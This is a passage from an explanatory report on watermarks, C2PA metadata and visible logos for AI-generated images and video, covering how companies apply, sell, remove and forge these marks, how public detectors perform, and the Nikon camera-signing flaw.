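Few providers met this need. BytePlus, ByteDance's business for corporate customers, signed a record of the exact version, which the researchers verified in all 187 clips from the three versions they bought repeatedly. A single clip from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.3 also passed, though its record named only the model. In all 142 clips from xAI's Grok, the signer had issued itself the certificate behind the signature, using a new one for each clip. Such a signature can reveal later changes to the file, but it doesn't prove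 who signed it. Runway's record failed validation. The Chinese marks named only the company, and outside buyers couldn't verify them.

A count of models with C2PA metadata thus includes some records that identify the source reliably and others that anyone could have forged. The record must also survive until it reaches viewers. The researchers repackaged and re-encoded a few clips with FFmpeg, a common video program. The C2PA metadata disappeared from all three Seedance clips and the one FLUX.3 clip, even when the researchers told FFmpeg to copy metadata. The Chinese marks survived with that instruction but disappeared without it. The test was small, but apps routinely perform these operations when they convert a video or add music. A mark in the original file is therefore weak evidence that viewers will benefit from it.

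### Which early results are out of date

Audit results can go out of date within days. Eight days after their main test, the TokenRhythm researchers bought another clip from each of six models and found that one, Kling 3.0 Pro, had begun adding C2PA metadata.

The Maastricht study's results for individual companies have also become dated. The study lists ChatGPT's images as having only C2PA metadata, but OpenAI has since added SynthID. It lists Gemini's images as having a watermark, ordinary metadata and no visible mark. Google has since introduced the visible sparkle and then made it optional, and IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, reports that Gemini now uses C2PA. xAI's images had ordinary metadata in the study, and by late 2026 the company was using C2PA for video, although with the self-issued certificates.

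*AI Watermarking* (2026) gives a more recent count, which is also out of date. It names Google, Meta and Amazon as the only companies known to have deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID, and the list was arguably incomplete already, because Rijsbosch and colleagues had detected an invisible watermark in Stability AI's images. *AI Watermarking* also describes visible marks from two companies outside the Maastricht sample. Snapchat adds a small ghost to its AI images, while Meta marks only photorealistic ones. Meta's approach puts the mark where it is most useful to viewers and keeps it off users' cartoons.

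These changes suggest that large providers mark more than they did in early 2025. They are much weaker evidence about small apps, which made up most of the Maastricht sample. No comparable audit appears to have replaced that sample's overall figure of 38%.

### Public detectors

In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked what public detection tools 13 companies offered. Laws in California and the EU were just beginning to require such tools. They selected companies with at least a million monthly users, the threshold in California's law at the time. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, image generators such as Midjourney, the avatar companies HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. It omitted Anthropic, which doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos.

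Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests, and only one company's detector recognised all the images from that company's own generator. This supports the prediction that providers announce marks more readily than they let outsiders test them. A company that relies on C2PA metadata may see less need for its own detector, because the standard already has a public checker. However, that checker doesn't work once the metadata is gone.

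The census covered large companies, which can best afford to build a detector, so smaller ones may well do worse. On 30 September, California abolished the million-user threshold that had exempted smaller companies from its rules, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. A repeat census would therefore have many more companies to examine.

Ordinary editing is one reason detectors miss their own company's images. In July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's detector on pictures from Meta's Muse Image generator, and it missed more than half after simple cropping (Sarwar 2026, *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse*). Meta replied, according to EBU, that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. That defense is weak for a tool meant for social media, where people often crop pictures. EBU staff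 also saw Google's detector fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

Detectors can also fail on unedited files. OpenAI's detector can't recognise images made before the company began watermarking them. It also accepts only still images and audio, so journalists checking OpenAI videos have resorted to uploading screenshots, according to EBU. ByteDance's detector covers several of the company's apps, including TikTok and CapCut, but accepts images only up to 20 megabytes.

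Customers can't easily compare detectors, which weakens the commercial reward for building a good one. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that the EU's marking rules require neither a common test nor an independent audit, and let each provider control the only tool that can detect its marks. A provider can therefore advertise a success rate from tests it chose. Outside tests such as the census help, but they can cover only the detectors that companies choose to open.

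Detection of AI text is further behind. According to Indicator, all AI providers in the EU had until 2 December 2026 to make their content detectable in some way. That day, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detectors.

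## Company logos on AI images and video: paid removal, free removal and forgery

Five of the nine generators with visible marks in the Maastricht audit let at least some users avoid the mark. Customers notice a logo, so they may pay to have it removed or remove it themselves, and a forger can easily copy it. All three happened to the logo on videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 within two weeks of the model's launch.

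### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with a social app for sharing videos made with it. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that "at launch" every video would have a visible mark and C2PA metadata. The company also kept internal search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora. The visible mark was a small cloud with cartoon eyes beside the word "Sora", and it moved around the frame. This made it harder to crop out than a logo fixed in a corner, but also more noticeable to viewers.

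The app reached a million downloads in five days. It got free advertising when people reposted its clips on other networks, but nobody has measured how many downloads the logo brought in.

Ways to remove the logo spread almost as quickly. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) found tutorials on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the launch. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported about half a dozen websites that offered to remove it. Its reporters tested three, and each removed the logo in seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told them this was "predictable", because removal tools had appeared within hours of earlier releases.

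NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tried a different free tool for removing the logo. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, reported that the tool took about four minutes and left some blurring where the logo had been. They thought an unsuspecting viewer could still mistake the result for real footage.

The C2PA metadata was supposed to identify a video even if its logo was removed. But Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that she had seen tools that defeated the metadata too. A video that had lost both its logo and its metadata could be traced only with OpenAI's internal tools, which viewers couldn't use.

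Some customers no longer needed a tool to remove the logo. Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025) collected user reports from around 11 October that the logo had disappeared for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's $200-a-month plan. The change applied to videos made from a text prompt, including old ones. Videos made from a still image kept the logo, as did all videos made on the $20 Plus plan. Developers using OpenAI's API had already been getting videos without the logo for some time.

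OpenAI had not announced the change, and other accounts partly conflict with these reports. A company spokesperson told NewsGuard that month that OpenAI added "visible, moving watermarks" to downloaded videos, without mentioning any exemption. In the OpenAI user forum thread *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, one Pro subscriber threatened to cancel because the logo was still there. OpenAI may have introduced the exemption gradually, or the subscriber may have been using still images.

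The evidence about the API is more consistent, since two people in the same thread also found no logo on its output. One of them suggested this was because developers had to verify their identity and accept terms on misuse. If so, OpenAI would know whom to hold responsible for a harmful video, but someone who came across the video later would still have no way to tell who made it.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, so any advertising value its logo had was not enough to keep the product open. Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that Sora used a lot of scarce computing power, while OpenAI wanted to focus on business customers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, and the API was to follow on 24 September. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported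 a plan to bring Sora back.

### Google's marks, from top-plan privilege to free choice

Google changed its terms more openly. On 30 May 2025, *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) announced a visible mark on all output from Google's video generator, Veo, except videos that subscribers to the top plan, Ultra, made in the film-making tool Flow. Google presented the mark as a way to help identify AI content, in addition to the SynthID watermark that it embeds in everything.

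That November, Google applied a similar rule to images. *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* stated that the sparkle would stay on images from free accounts and the mid-priced Pro plan, but not on those from Ultra subscribers or AI Studio, a tool for developers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported these terms on 20 November. Google explained that professional work needs a "clean visual canvas". This is very close to McAfee's condition for profitable damage, because the customers who pay the most are also the ones a logo bothers the most.

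Some customers found the rules confusing. A reply to Lashari's complaint about the sparkle in Flow, *forced visible STAR watermark breaks Gemini Nano Banana Pro image-to-image*, said that AI Studio did add the mark, and that users could remove it by linking a paid API key. The fault that put marks on Ultra subscribers' videos in March 2026 may have arisen because Google was merging several creative tools into one system. According to a forum expert cited by PiunikaWeb, that system added the mark when it could not confirm a customer's plan. Adding the mark in case of doubt is good for provenance, but it annoys customers who have paid to avoid it.

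In July 2026 Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of Gemini, asked users for their biggest complaints. Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026) reported that thousands responded and that removing the visible mark was among the ten most common requests. On 14 August Google added a setting that turns the mark off. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) quoted Woodward calling it a "papercut fixed". The setting covered Gemini and Flow first, with Google Search to follow. Every file still carries the SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata.

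In less than 15 months, an exclusive benefit of Google's most expensive plan became free, as economic theory predicts for a market with many similar products. Android Authority had pointed out three weeks before the change that ChatGPT and Midjourney were already producing images without a visible mark. TechRadar noted that Google gave no specific reason, but the change came weeks after users had complained about the mark. Companies have more reason to act on such complaints when users can easily switch to another product.

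### Higgsfield and the remaining paid plans

Higgsfield, which sells access to a range of AI video and image models, still charges for logo removal. Its *Why is there a watermark, and how do I remove it?* set out these terms as of August 2026. Whichever model the customer uses, Higgsfield puts its logo on everything from a free account and omits it for paying subscribers. The company doesn't sell removal separately or remove logos from existing files, so a free user who wants a video without the logo has to subscribe and generate it again, perhaps with a different result. If the subscription lapses, the logo returns on new work.

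Higgsfield also tells customers that it "may embed" invisible markers or metadata, and that upgrading doesn't remove them. This is better for viewers than the practice of the three generators in the Maastricht study that charged for clean images, where the researchers found no machine-readable mark. But no one can tell from Higgsfield's wording whether a given video has a hidden mark or which detector would find it.

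| Product and date of terms | Who gets the visible mark | Who can avoid it | Other marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo, May 2025 | Everyone else | Ultra subscribers in Flow | SynthID |
| Sora 2, October 2025 (user reports) | Free and Plus users; Pro users starting from an image | Pro users starting from text; API customers | C2PA metadata |
| Gemini images, November 2025 | Free and Pro users | Ultra subscribers; AI Studio users | SynthID |
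| Gemini and Flow, since August 2026 | Anyone who leaves the setting on | Everyone, except where law requires the mark | SynthID and C2PA metadata |
| Higgsfield, August 2026 | Free users | All paying users | Possibly hidden marks |

Countries differ on whether a company may legally sell or give away logo removal. What remains in the file matters more to viewers than whether the customer paid. A Gemini picture without its sparkle still has two marks that software can read, and a suspicious viewer can check for them. Most viewers won't check, so even under Google's terms they lose the visible sign that the picture is AI-generated.

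### What paying customers say

Customers' complaints help explain why companies allow their logos to be removed. In *Why Watermarks Devalue AI Products and Should Be Removed*, a thread about the first version of Sora on OpenAI's forum, one participant wrote that a visible mark signals to people that they have paid for a "crippled" product. This participant thought that reducing the resolution on cheaper plans would be enough. Another suspected that OpenAI had an invisible mark for tracing videos and added the visible one only to sell upgrades.

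Sora 2 drew similar complaints. The person who started *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?* found the videos unusable for professional work and good only for sharing with friends. This user also noticed that the Sora videos on OpenAI's own YouTube channel had no logo. A customer on the business plan called the moving logo distracting and offered to verify their identity to have it removed. In *How to remove Sora 2 watermark from the video?*, a user asked whether a higher plan or license would provide a copy without the logo, and paid removal is designed for such customers.

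Google received the same complaint about Omni, its newer video model. *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind* says the visible logo rules out every use "from an instagram post to a feature film", but does not object to the invisible watermark. SAM's thread also recommends replacing visible marks with invisible ones. These users say they do not object to provenance, but that is easy to say while few people check for invisible marks.

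A handful of forum posts can't show how many customers feel this way, especially since people who don't mind a logo have no reason to start a thread about it. Google's list of requests is better evidence because thousands of people contributed, but they were volunteers answering a call for complaints. Neither source shows how many customers left a provider because of a logo, which a provider would need to know to calculate its losses.

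### Logos in circulation

There appears to be no figure for what share of the most-watched Sora videos still had the logo when people saw them. In the individual cases, some videos still had it and others did not.

Some popular copies had lost the logo. In one AI video, a woman on a subway train proposes to a stranger, who accepts. A TikTok copy without a logo had almost 5 million likes when 404 Media wrote about it. Lead Stories' *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real* (2025) traced a series of fake arrests to a creator with at least two Sora accounts. Several of the videos still had the logo, but the fact-checkers warned that copies shared by other accounts often lack both the logo and the creator's own disclosure. Most of the audience may therefore never learn that a video is AI-generated, even if its creator said so.

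Other videos kept the logo and deceived people anyway. Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying left-wing protesters in October 2025. All three collected millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok with the logo visible, and many users appeared to believe them. A Canadian Press fact-check, CFJC Today's *How Sora’s AI videos made going viral easy* (2025), also reported that many of the gripping fakes in people's feeds still carried an AI app's mark.

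One explanation is that people don't know what the logo means. The user who complained about professional work had informally asked an unknown number of people about the Sora logo, and they either didn't recognise it or thought it came from video-editing software. The mistake is natural, because free editing apps also put their logos on videos. Only people who know what Sora is can tell from its logo that a video is AI-generated. The word "AI" would have made this clear to more people, but it would have promoted OpenAI's brand less.

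Fact-checkers' archives can't supply the missing figure either. Fakes with a logo are quicker to expose, so they are probably overrepresented among published fact-checks. Fake videos that had their logos removed and were never detected are the hardest to count.

### What chatbots see when the logo is gone

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a video is real, and NewsGuard tested how much the answer depends on the logo. For *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), analysts made 20 Sora videos that presented false news stories and used a free tool to remove the logo from a copy of each. They uploaded both versions to three chatbots and asked whether each video was real and whether AI had generated it, which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version. They counted an answer as a failure if it did not identify the video as AI-generated.

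| Chatbot | Failures with logo | Failures without logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

In total, failures rose from 15 of 120 answers to 106 of 120. Each total covers only 20 videos, with six answers per video, but the difference is far too large to be due to sampling chance. The logo also seemed to make the chatbots search more thoroughly for fact-checks of the story itself. But Grok once misread the logo and attributed a fake report about fighter jets to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

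ChatGPT's result is striking because OpenAI made both the chatbot and the videos. OpenAI confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not tell whether content was AI-generated. The company has since launched a checker for its own output, but it does not cover video.

The analysts also gave Gemini five images from Google's own generator after removing the visible mark, and it recognised all five. Removing the Gemini sparkle left the invisible SynthID watermark in place, whereas removing the Sora logo left chatbots with almost no other evidence to use. Five images is a very small sample, and Google's detector has failed elsewhere, but the contrast shows how an invisible watermark can help identify AI content after the visible mark is gone.

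### The TikTok precedent

Logos on shared videos were a marketing tool well before AI generators used them. When someone saves a video from TikTok, the app usually adds its logo and the creator's username, which move around the screen. If the video appears on Instagram or in a group chat, the logo advertises TikTok to people who may not have the app, and the username credits the creator. The Sora logo worked in much the same way, and Sora was also a social app competing for viewers.

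In February 2021 Instagram told creators that it would recommend videos less in Reels, its rival to TikTok, if they visibly came from another app, for example because they had a logo. Instagram said that users found recycled videos less satisfying, but the policy also reduced free advertising for TikTok. It gave even creators with nothing to hide a good reason to post copies without the TikTok logo if they wanted to reach audiences on both apps.

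A TikTok logo shows only where a video was posted, so little is lost when a creator removes it. If creators faced the same pressure to remove an AI generator's logo, they would be removing evidence that the video is artificial. Even honest uploaders will want to remove the logo if a platform treats it as a competitor's advertisement. A neutral label avoids this conflict because the platform would have no competitive reason to demote it, though creators might still remove it for fear of the disclosure penalty.

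### Forged logos

People can also add a logo to genuine footage so that viewers dismiss it as AI. By 11 October 2025, less than two weeks after Sora 2 came out, Roboin Blog was reporting tools made specifically to put the Sora logo on ordinary videos, and warned that people could use them for this purpose.

Careful fact-checkers already allow for forged logos. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, examined a viral video in which a woman sees someone fall and remarks, "Another one is gone." Its first clue was a Veo logo in the corner. Annie Lab noted that anyone could have added the logo to authentic footage, so it looked for other evidence. A Google image search detected an invisible mark, which confirmed that Google's AI had made the video.

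Documented cases of a forged AI logo on real footage are hard to find, and the known attempts to discredit real videos relied on other methods. During the Iran war of 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumors that a missile had killed or maimed him. NewsGuard found an X user citing an AI detection tool to claim that the genuine video was fake. RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025) describes two older attempts made without technical evidence. Lawyers for Tesla suggested that recordings of exaggerated claims by its chief executive might be deepfakes, and an Australian politician tried to discredit footage of himself snorting a white substance.

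Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. As people learn how convincing fakes can be, guilty people find it easier to deny real evidence. They could point to a forged logo to support the denial. Such forgeries may be rare because denial alone often works well enough. They may also go unnoticed, since people who believe a logo is genuine have no reason to report it.

A low rate of forgery could still do a lot of damage. Suppose that of every 100 videos with a Sora logo, 95 came from Sora and five are real footage with a forged logo. A viewer who trusts the logo will be right 95% of the time. But people have little reason to forge a logo on trivial footage, so the five errors would probably involve police violence, political scandals or war, where mistakes matter most. A signed C2PA record from a camera would help expose such a forgery, if the person who filmed the event had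 one.

### What logos are still good for

The main argument for a logo is that viewers can see it without first suspecting the video is AI-generated or finding the right company's detector.

Fact-checkers find visible logos useful. Miller (2025), in *Video Of Smiling Riot Policeman Pepper Spraying Woman With Shaved Head*, identified the video as AI-generated from its Sora marks and then traced it to an account that specialised in improbable wild animal videos. In June 2025 a video circulated that supposedly showed Iranian missiles hitting an American airbase in Qatar. The claim was believable because Iran had in fact attacked the base. Full Fact's *AI-generated video shared with claims it shows Iran attack on US airbase* pointed to the older Sora mark, a waveform that turns into OpenAI's logo, in the corner of the picture. Experts supported the conclusion, but any reader could check the mark,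 whereas readers can seldom check a detector's result.

Logos also need no upkeep once a video is in circulation, an advantage that Sora's closure made clear. An invisible watermark is useful only while someone runs a matching detector, and OpenAI's internal search tools work only while the company maintains them. OpenAI plans to delete users' Sora data permanently. However, fewer people will recognise the Sora logo as memory of the product fades.

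Farid and Tobac both told 404 Media that easy removal was no reason to give up on visible marks. Tobac called them "the bare minimum" and also wanted social networks to detect and label AI content at upload. Visible marks do seem useful for the many people who share AI videos without meaning to deceive, since they have no particular reason to remove a logo unless it spoils the picture or a platform penalises it. Someone who does mean to deceive can remove the logo in seconds, and its absence may make the fake more convincing to viewers who have learned to look for one.

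Logos face commercial pressure mostly because they are conspicuous and represent a brand. Rivals would object less to a small neutral label, and more viewers would learn from it that AI was involved, although professionals would still want it removed and forgers could copy it just as easily. But a provider gets no advertising from a neutral label, so it has less reason to add one unless a law or a large customer requires it.

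## When a provenance mark is itself a selling point

Although some customers pay to avoid the Gemini sparkle, others pay to have a provenance mark. A press photographer may want proof that a picture came from a camera, and an advertising agency may want a signed record of who made its client's images. Companies that serve these customers have a commercial reason to make their marks durable, hard to forge and easy to check, because few people will keep paying for a mark that nobody believes. But buyers can rarely test a mark themselves, so a seller can also profit by overstating what it proves or keeping quiet when it fails.

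### Cameras and phones that sign pictures

Leica advertises its M11-P as the first camera with Content Credentials. On its website, Leica promises that every photo will be "a hallmark of credibility". The chairman of its supervisory board, Andreas Kaufmann, says the credentials will re-establish Leica cameras as "authoritative tools in the documentation of world events". The press simplified this further, as in TechRadar's *Meet the Leica M11-P rangefinder, the world’s first anti-AI camera*. The camera signs a record of the picture's origin but doesn't detect AI, so the record would be just as valid for a photograph of a screen showing an AI image.

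Sony tries to close this loophole by having its cameras record depth information at the moment of exposure. This can show that the subject was three-dimensional, although the system sometimes can't decide. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony offered the system only to news organisations from 2023 and opened it to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. In *Camera Authenticity Solution*, Sony promotes the system by saying that proof of capture "carries greater value" as real and fake become harder to tell apart, but notes in a footnote that the service does not verify whether what the photo supposedly shows is true.

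Sony charges photographers to add a provenance mark, the reverse of charging users to remove one. A photographer needs a $24.99-a-year license to sign pictures with the camera. Sony then issues web reports on individual pictures. One report a month is free, and monthly plans cost $7.99 for 30 or $19.99 for 100. With the license, the 30-report plan costs about $121 a year, or 34 cents a report if the photographer uses all 360. A photojournalist might recover that with one extra commission, but most people who photograph their holidays have no reason to pay it.

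Google includes the same kind of proof as a standard feature of its Pixel 10 phones, whose camera app attaches C2PA metadata to every JPEG photo. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the process. A security chip generates and stores a signing key. The phone then sends Google's certification service evidence that the device is genuine, that the request comes from the real camera app, and how recently the software received security updates. Google's service checks the device before issuing a certificate, whereas xAI issued its certificates to itself. Google doesn't learn who the user is. Each certificate signs only one picture, so nobody can link two pictures through their signatures. A trusted clock inside the phone lets it timestamp pictures even without a network connection.

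Google's motives are partly competitive. Lynch and Hanna point out that the Pixel camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines, and that the only mobile apps that can achieve it are on Android. Google sits on C2PA's steering committee and is helping to define future ratings that depend even more on hardware. Higher standards would benefit viewers, but they would also favor Google, which makes its own security chips.

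Lynch and Hanna would also divide media into items that come with proof of how they were made and items that don't, instead of the usual "AI" and "not AI". They cite research on the implied truth effect, in which people who see labels on some AI content wrongly assume that everything unlabeled is genuine. Their approach is sounder, and it also suits Google, because ordinary pictures from many rival phones would lack that proof. For example, according to Wondrasek's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (2026), Samsung's Galaxy S25 attaches C2PA metadata only to pictures created or edited with generative AI.

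The makers' own statements, with the accounts by Stout and Wondrasek, show how much the terms differ:

| Maker | Whose pictures get a signed record | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Leica | Owners of several models, including the M11-P | Built into the camera |
| Sony | News organisations; individuals since December 2026 | Annual license for individuals |
| Canon | News organisations using the EOS R1 or EOS R5 Mark II | Launched in May 2026, first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
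| Nikon | Owners of the Z6III, briefly in 2025 | Suspended |
| Google | Everyone who takes a JPEG photo with the Pixel 10 camera app | Standard feature |
| Samsung | Galaxy S25 users, for AI pictures only | Standard feature |

Sony charges for proof of a picture's origin, which gives it a direct reason to keep that proof reliable but also means few pictures have it. Google's approach covers far more pictures, including those taken by people who never thought about provenance, so it does more to make a missing record suspicious.

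### Nikon's revoked credentials

Nikon was the first camera maker to join C2PA, in 2021. On its sales page for the Nikon Authenticity Service, it offered to protect news organisations and photographers from AI-generated misinformation. The Z6III became the first camera to support the service, through a software update on 27 August 2025. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need "a high level of trustworthiness".

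Eight days later Nikon confirmed a serious flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, would accept a picture from a camera without the C2PA function and sign the result. Nikon suspended the service, which was still officially in beta. Horshack then made the camera sign an AI picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He converted the picture to Nikon's raw file format, inserted the data into a file from a second Z6III, and used the multiple-exposure mode to obtain a valid signature.

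Later that month, Nikon told registered users that it was invalidating every certificate it had issued for the service. Their existing pictures, including genuine ones, could no longer count as proven. Nikon did this even though it hurt its earliest customers, and Horshack said the company had done everything possible to deal with the flaw quickly. This supports the argument that a company selling trust will protect its mark.

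But the revocation didn't fully work. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that photographers could keep signing new pictures if they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud service. Public checking tools also didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so Horshack's fakes passed unless users turned that check on. Nikon could not change the default in other people's software.

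In the passages of Nikon's email that PetaPixel published, the company called the flaw "a technical issue" and did not explain that the camera could sign a fake. Nikon sent the email to registered users of the service, so it may not have reached the editors and viewers who relied on those users' pictures.

*Nikon Image Space is no more* (Nikon Rumors, 2026) noted in August that the service was still disabled, and it had not returned by December. Nikon may be unwilling to relaunch a mark it can't secure, or it may have found that too few customers wanted the service to justify fixing it. Credentials were only one feature of an update that also added bird detection to the camera's autofocus.

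*Caim 1 camera aims to prove footage is genuine* (Templado, 2026) describes a camera in development with a built-in security chip for this purpose. A flaw like Nikon's could ruin a company that sold little besides proof of authenticity. Its owners would therefore have more reason than Nikon to test the camera thoroughly, but they would also be more tempted to hide any flaw they found too late.

### "No AI" badges

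Some marks advertise the absence of AI. GadgetBond's *Sony launches Camera Verify to prove photo authenticity* (2026) shows a sample of Sony's new report with the lines "Camera captured" and "No AI edit". "Camera captured" is easier to support because the camera signs the picture when it takes it, while "No AI edit" requires a reliable account of everything that happened to the picture afterwards. Sony tells photographers that they can keep the authenticity information by editing in software that supports C2PA, but that record depends on the software declaring its edits correctly.

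Some items in a Sony report are compulsory, and photographers can choose which of the others appear. If the line about AI is optional, clients should be suspicious when it is missing, but many won't know it exists.

Sony's service is too new to have a record of use, and reliable figures are hard to find on how many creators display other "human-made" badges or how often anyone checks them. If audiences will pay more for human work, creators who secretly used AI gain the most from a badge that rests only on their word. A seller of human-made badges would also lose income by rejecting applicants, unless buyers could tell a strict badge from a lax one.

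### Content Credentials as a brand

Adobe is a leading promoter of Content Credentials and sells products that use them. With Twitter and the New York Times, it launched the Content Authenticity Initiative, a community that promotes the Content Credentials standard. In 2021 it founded C2PA, which writes the standard, with the BBC, Microsoft, Intel, the chip designer Arm and Truepic, a company that verifies images. In *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises*, Adobe offers businesses signing certificates and persistent watermarks for their published material, and assures them that "trust is now built in".

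These sales have given Adobe a reason to fix the standard's main weakness, which is that metadata is easily lost. When customers apply Content Credentials to their work, Adobe also adds an invisible watermark and a digital fingerprint so that software can recover a stripped record. An illustrator who wants credit for a picture would have little use for a record that disappeared at the first upload, so a lasting record serves both the customer and the viewer. Customers who fear the disclosure penalty don't share the viewer's interest in a lasting record, and AI providers that serve them have much less reason to make marks last.

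In October 2023 C2PA gave its standard a logo, a small pin containing the letters "CR". According to C2PA's *Introducing Official Content Credentials Icon* (2023), the design took two years, had to convey trust, and should one day be as familiar as the copyright symbol. A viewer who moves a cursor over the pin sees who made the item and with what tools, including any generative AI. The advertising group Publicis, whose clients can pay for provenance, was among the first companies to support the pin. Jem Ripley, who ran its digital business, mentioned clients' "brand safety against the risks of synthetic content".

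C2PA's pin shows only that a record exists, and an AI image can carry one as legitimately as a news photograph can, so C2PA overstated the pin's meaning when it described it as a signal of "trustworthy digital content". C2PA also made the design free for anyone to use and suggested etching it into pictures, where a forger could draw it just as easily. A pin is good evidence only if the viewer's own software displays it after checking the signature.

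Companies that share a brand each have less reason to protect it, because a careless signer damages everyone's reputation but suffers only part of the harm. For years the rules did little to prevent this. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* reports that companies could join the initiative's interim list of trusted signers by doing little more than emailing a certificate. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. Material signed earlier with a valid certificate still passes under the old rules.

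Companies must now pass a conformance program before checkers will treat new signatures as trusted. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the program, which began in June 2025, to those that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi products. The strictness of the checks matters more, and Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk about the plans, describes a first phase in which companies could declare their own compliance.

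C2PA tells consumers that they "can trust that C2PA data was captured correctly" because a trusted product signed it. Horshack's pug image shows that this claim is too strong, since a camera put a genuine signature on a fake. A stricter program should make such failures rarer but can't rule them out.

### Members, products and signed pictures

Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) reported more than 3,700 members in October 2024. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, published by the initiative, put the number above 6,000 at the end of 2025. Membership is "free and open to all", according to the initiative's *Build a more trustworthy web*, so these figures measure interest in the standard but not how many members use it.

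C2PA has blurred the distinction between membership and use. In a version of its fifth-anniversary announcement last edited on 13 February 2026, C2PA (2026) wrote that thousands of companies and organisations implement the standard and contribute to its development. By 23 February, it had changed this to more than 6,000 members and affiliates that "have live applications" of Content Credentials. The new number matches the initiative's membership count, so C2PA may have counted everyone who joined as a user.

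Camera makers can join a provenance effort without implementing its standard. Adobe's 2024 member count included all of the "Big Five" camera makers. Yet Stout reported in December 2026 that Fujifilm and Panasonic had backed the standard without releasing a solution, though Wondrasek had listed both among the companies with C2PA-capable products nine months earlier. C2PA's public list of products that have passed the conformance program is better evidence than membership or a maker's advertising, but it doesn't show how many pictures those products sign.

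In 2024, C2PA announced four new steering committee members that run AI generators: Google in February, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. A seat gives a company influence over the rules, and joining soon after a rival keeps it from looking less responsible. A company can get both benefits before it marks any content or shows anyone a label, and some members have been slow to label posts on their own platforms.

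The standard appears to be used far less than the membership figures suggest. According to Wondrasek, the Reuters Institute estimates that fewer than 1% of published news images and videos have C2PA metadata. That is discouraging, because news publishers are among those with the most to gain from proving their pictures are genuine. If demand for trust were enough to spread the standard, they should have adopted it first. Cost and old equipment may explain part of the delay, and Canon (2026) launched its system for news organisations only in May.

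TikTok had labeled far more items as AI-generated, over 3 billion by July 2026. C2PA (2026) cited this total when announcing the adoption of Content Credentials "at a global scale". But TikTok reached it using C2PA metadata, invisible watermarks, creator education and labeling tools, and the announcement does not break the total down by method.

The initiative's review of 2025 also fits the concern about silence, because it celebrates the Pixel 10, a Sony video camera and the conformance program but does not mention Nikon's suspension.

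### SynthID, a watermark that competitors share

Google reported in May 2026 that it had put SynthID watermarks on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. By October its total had passed 180 billion items. These are Google's own counts of what AI tools produced, and many of the files may never have reached an audience.

Other companies have adopted the watermark. OpenAI extended its use from images to audio in July, and Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use it. Google has announced that its detector will soon recognise marks from Apple.

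Companies rarely volunteer to put a competitor's mark on their products, and Instagram discouraged videos with TikTok's logo. Google's SynthID watermark avoids this problem because it is invisible, so an OpenAI image that carries it doesn't advertise Google to viewers. OpenAI had experimented with marks of its own, including an audio watermark. Adopting SynthID spared it the work of making an image watermark robust and persuading others to support the detector.

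Adoption also reduces companies' fear of being the only one to watermark. A ChatGPT customer who objects to an invisible watermark can't avoid it by switching to Gemini, and perhaps soon not by switching to Apple's tools either. This benefits Google and its partners, although customers can still use an open model or a provider outside the group.

Google gains more than its partners. Each new partner makes SynthID more useful to journalists, platforms and regulators, and strengthens Google's claim to have set the industry standard. Google can also use the watermark to recognise partners' output when it assembles training data. The partners get a ready-made mark and a reputation for acting responsibly, but they depend on a rival's technology. A single method of removing or forging SynthID could threaten the marks of every company that uses it. OpenAI limits that risk by also attaching C2PA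 metadata.

### The public detector

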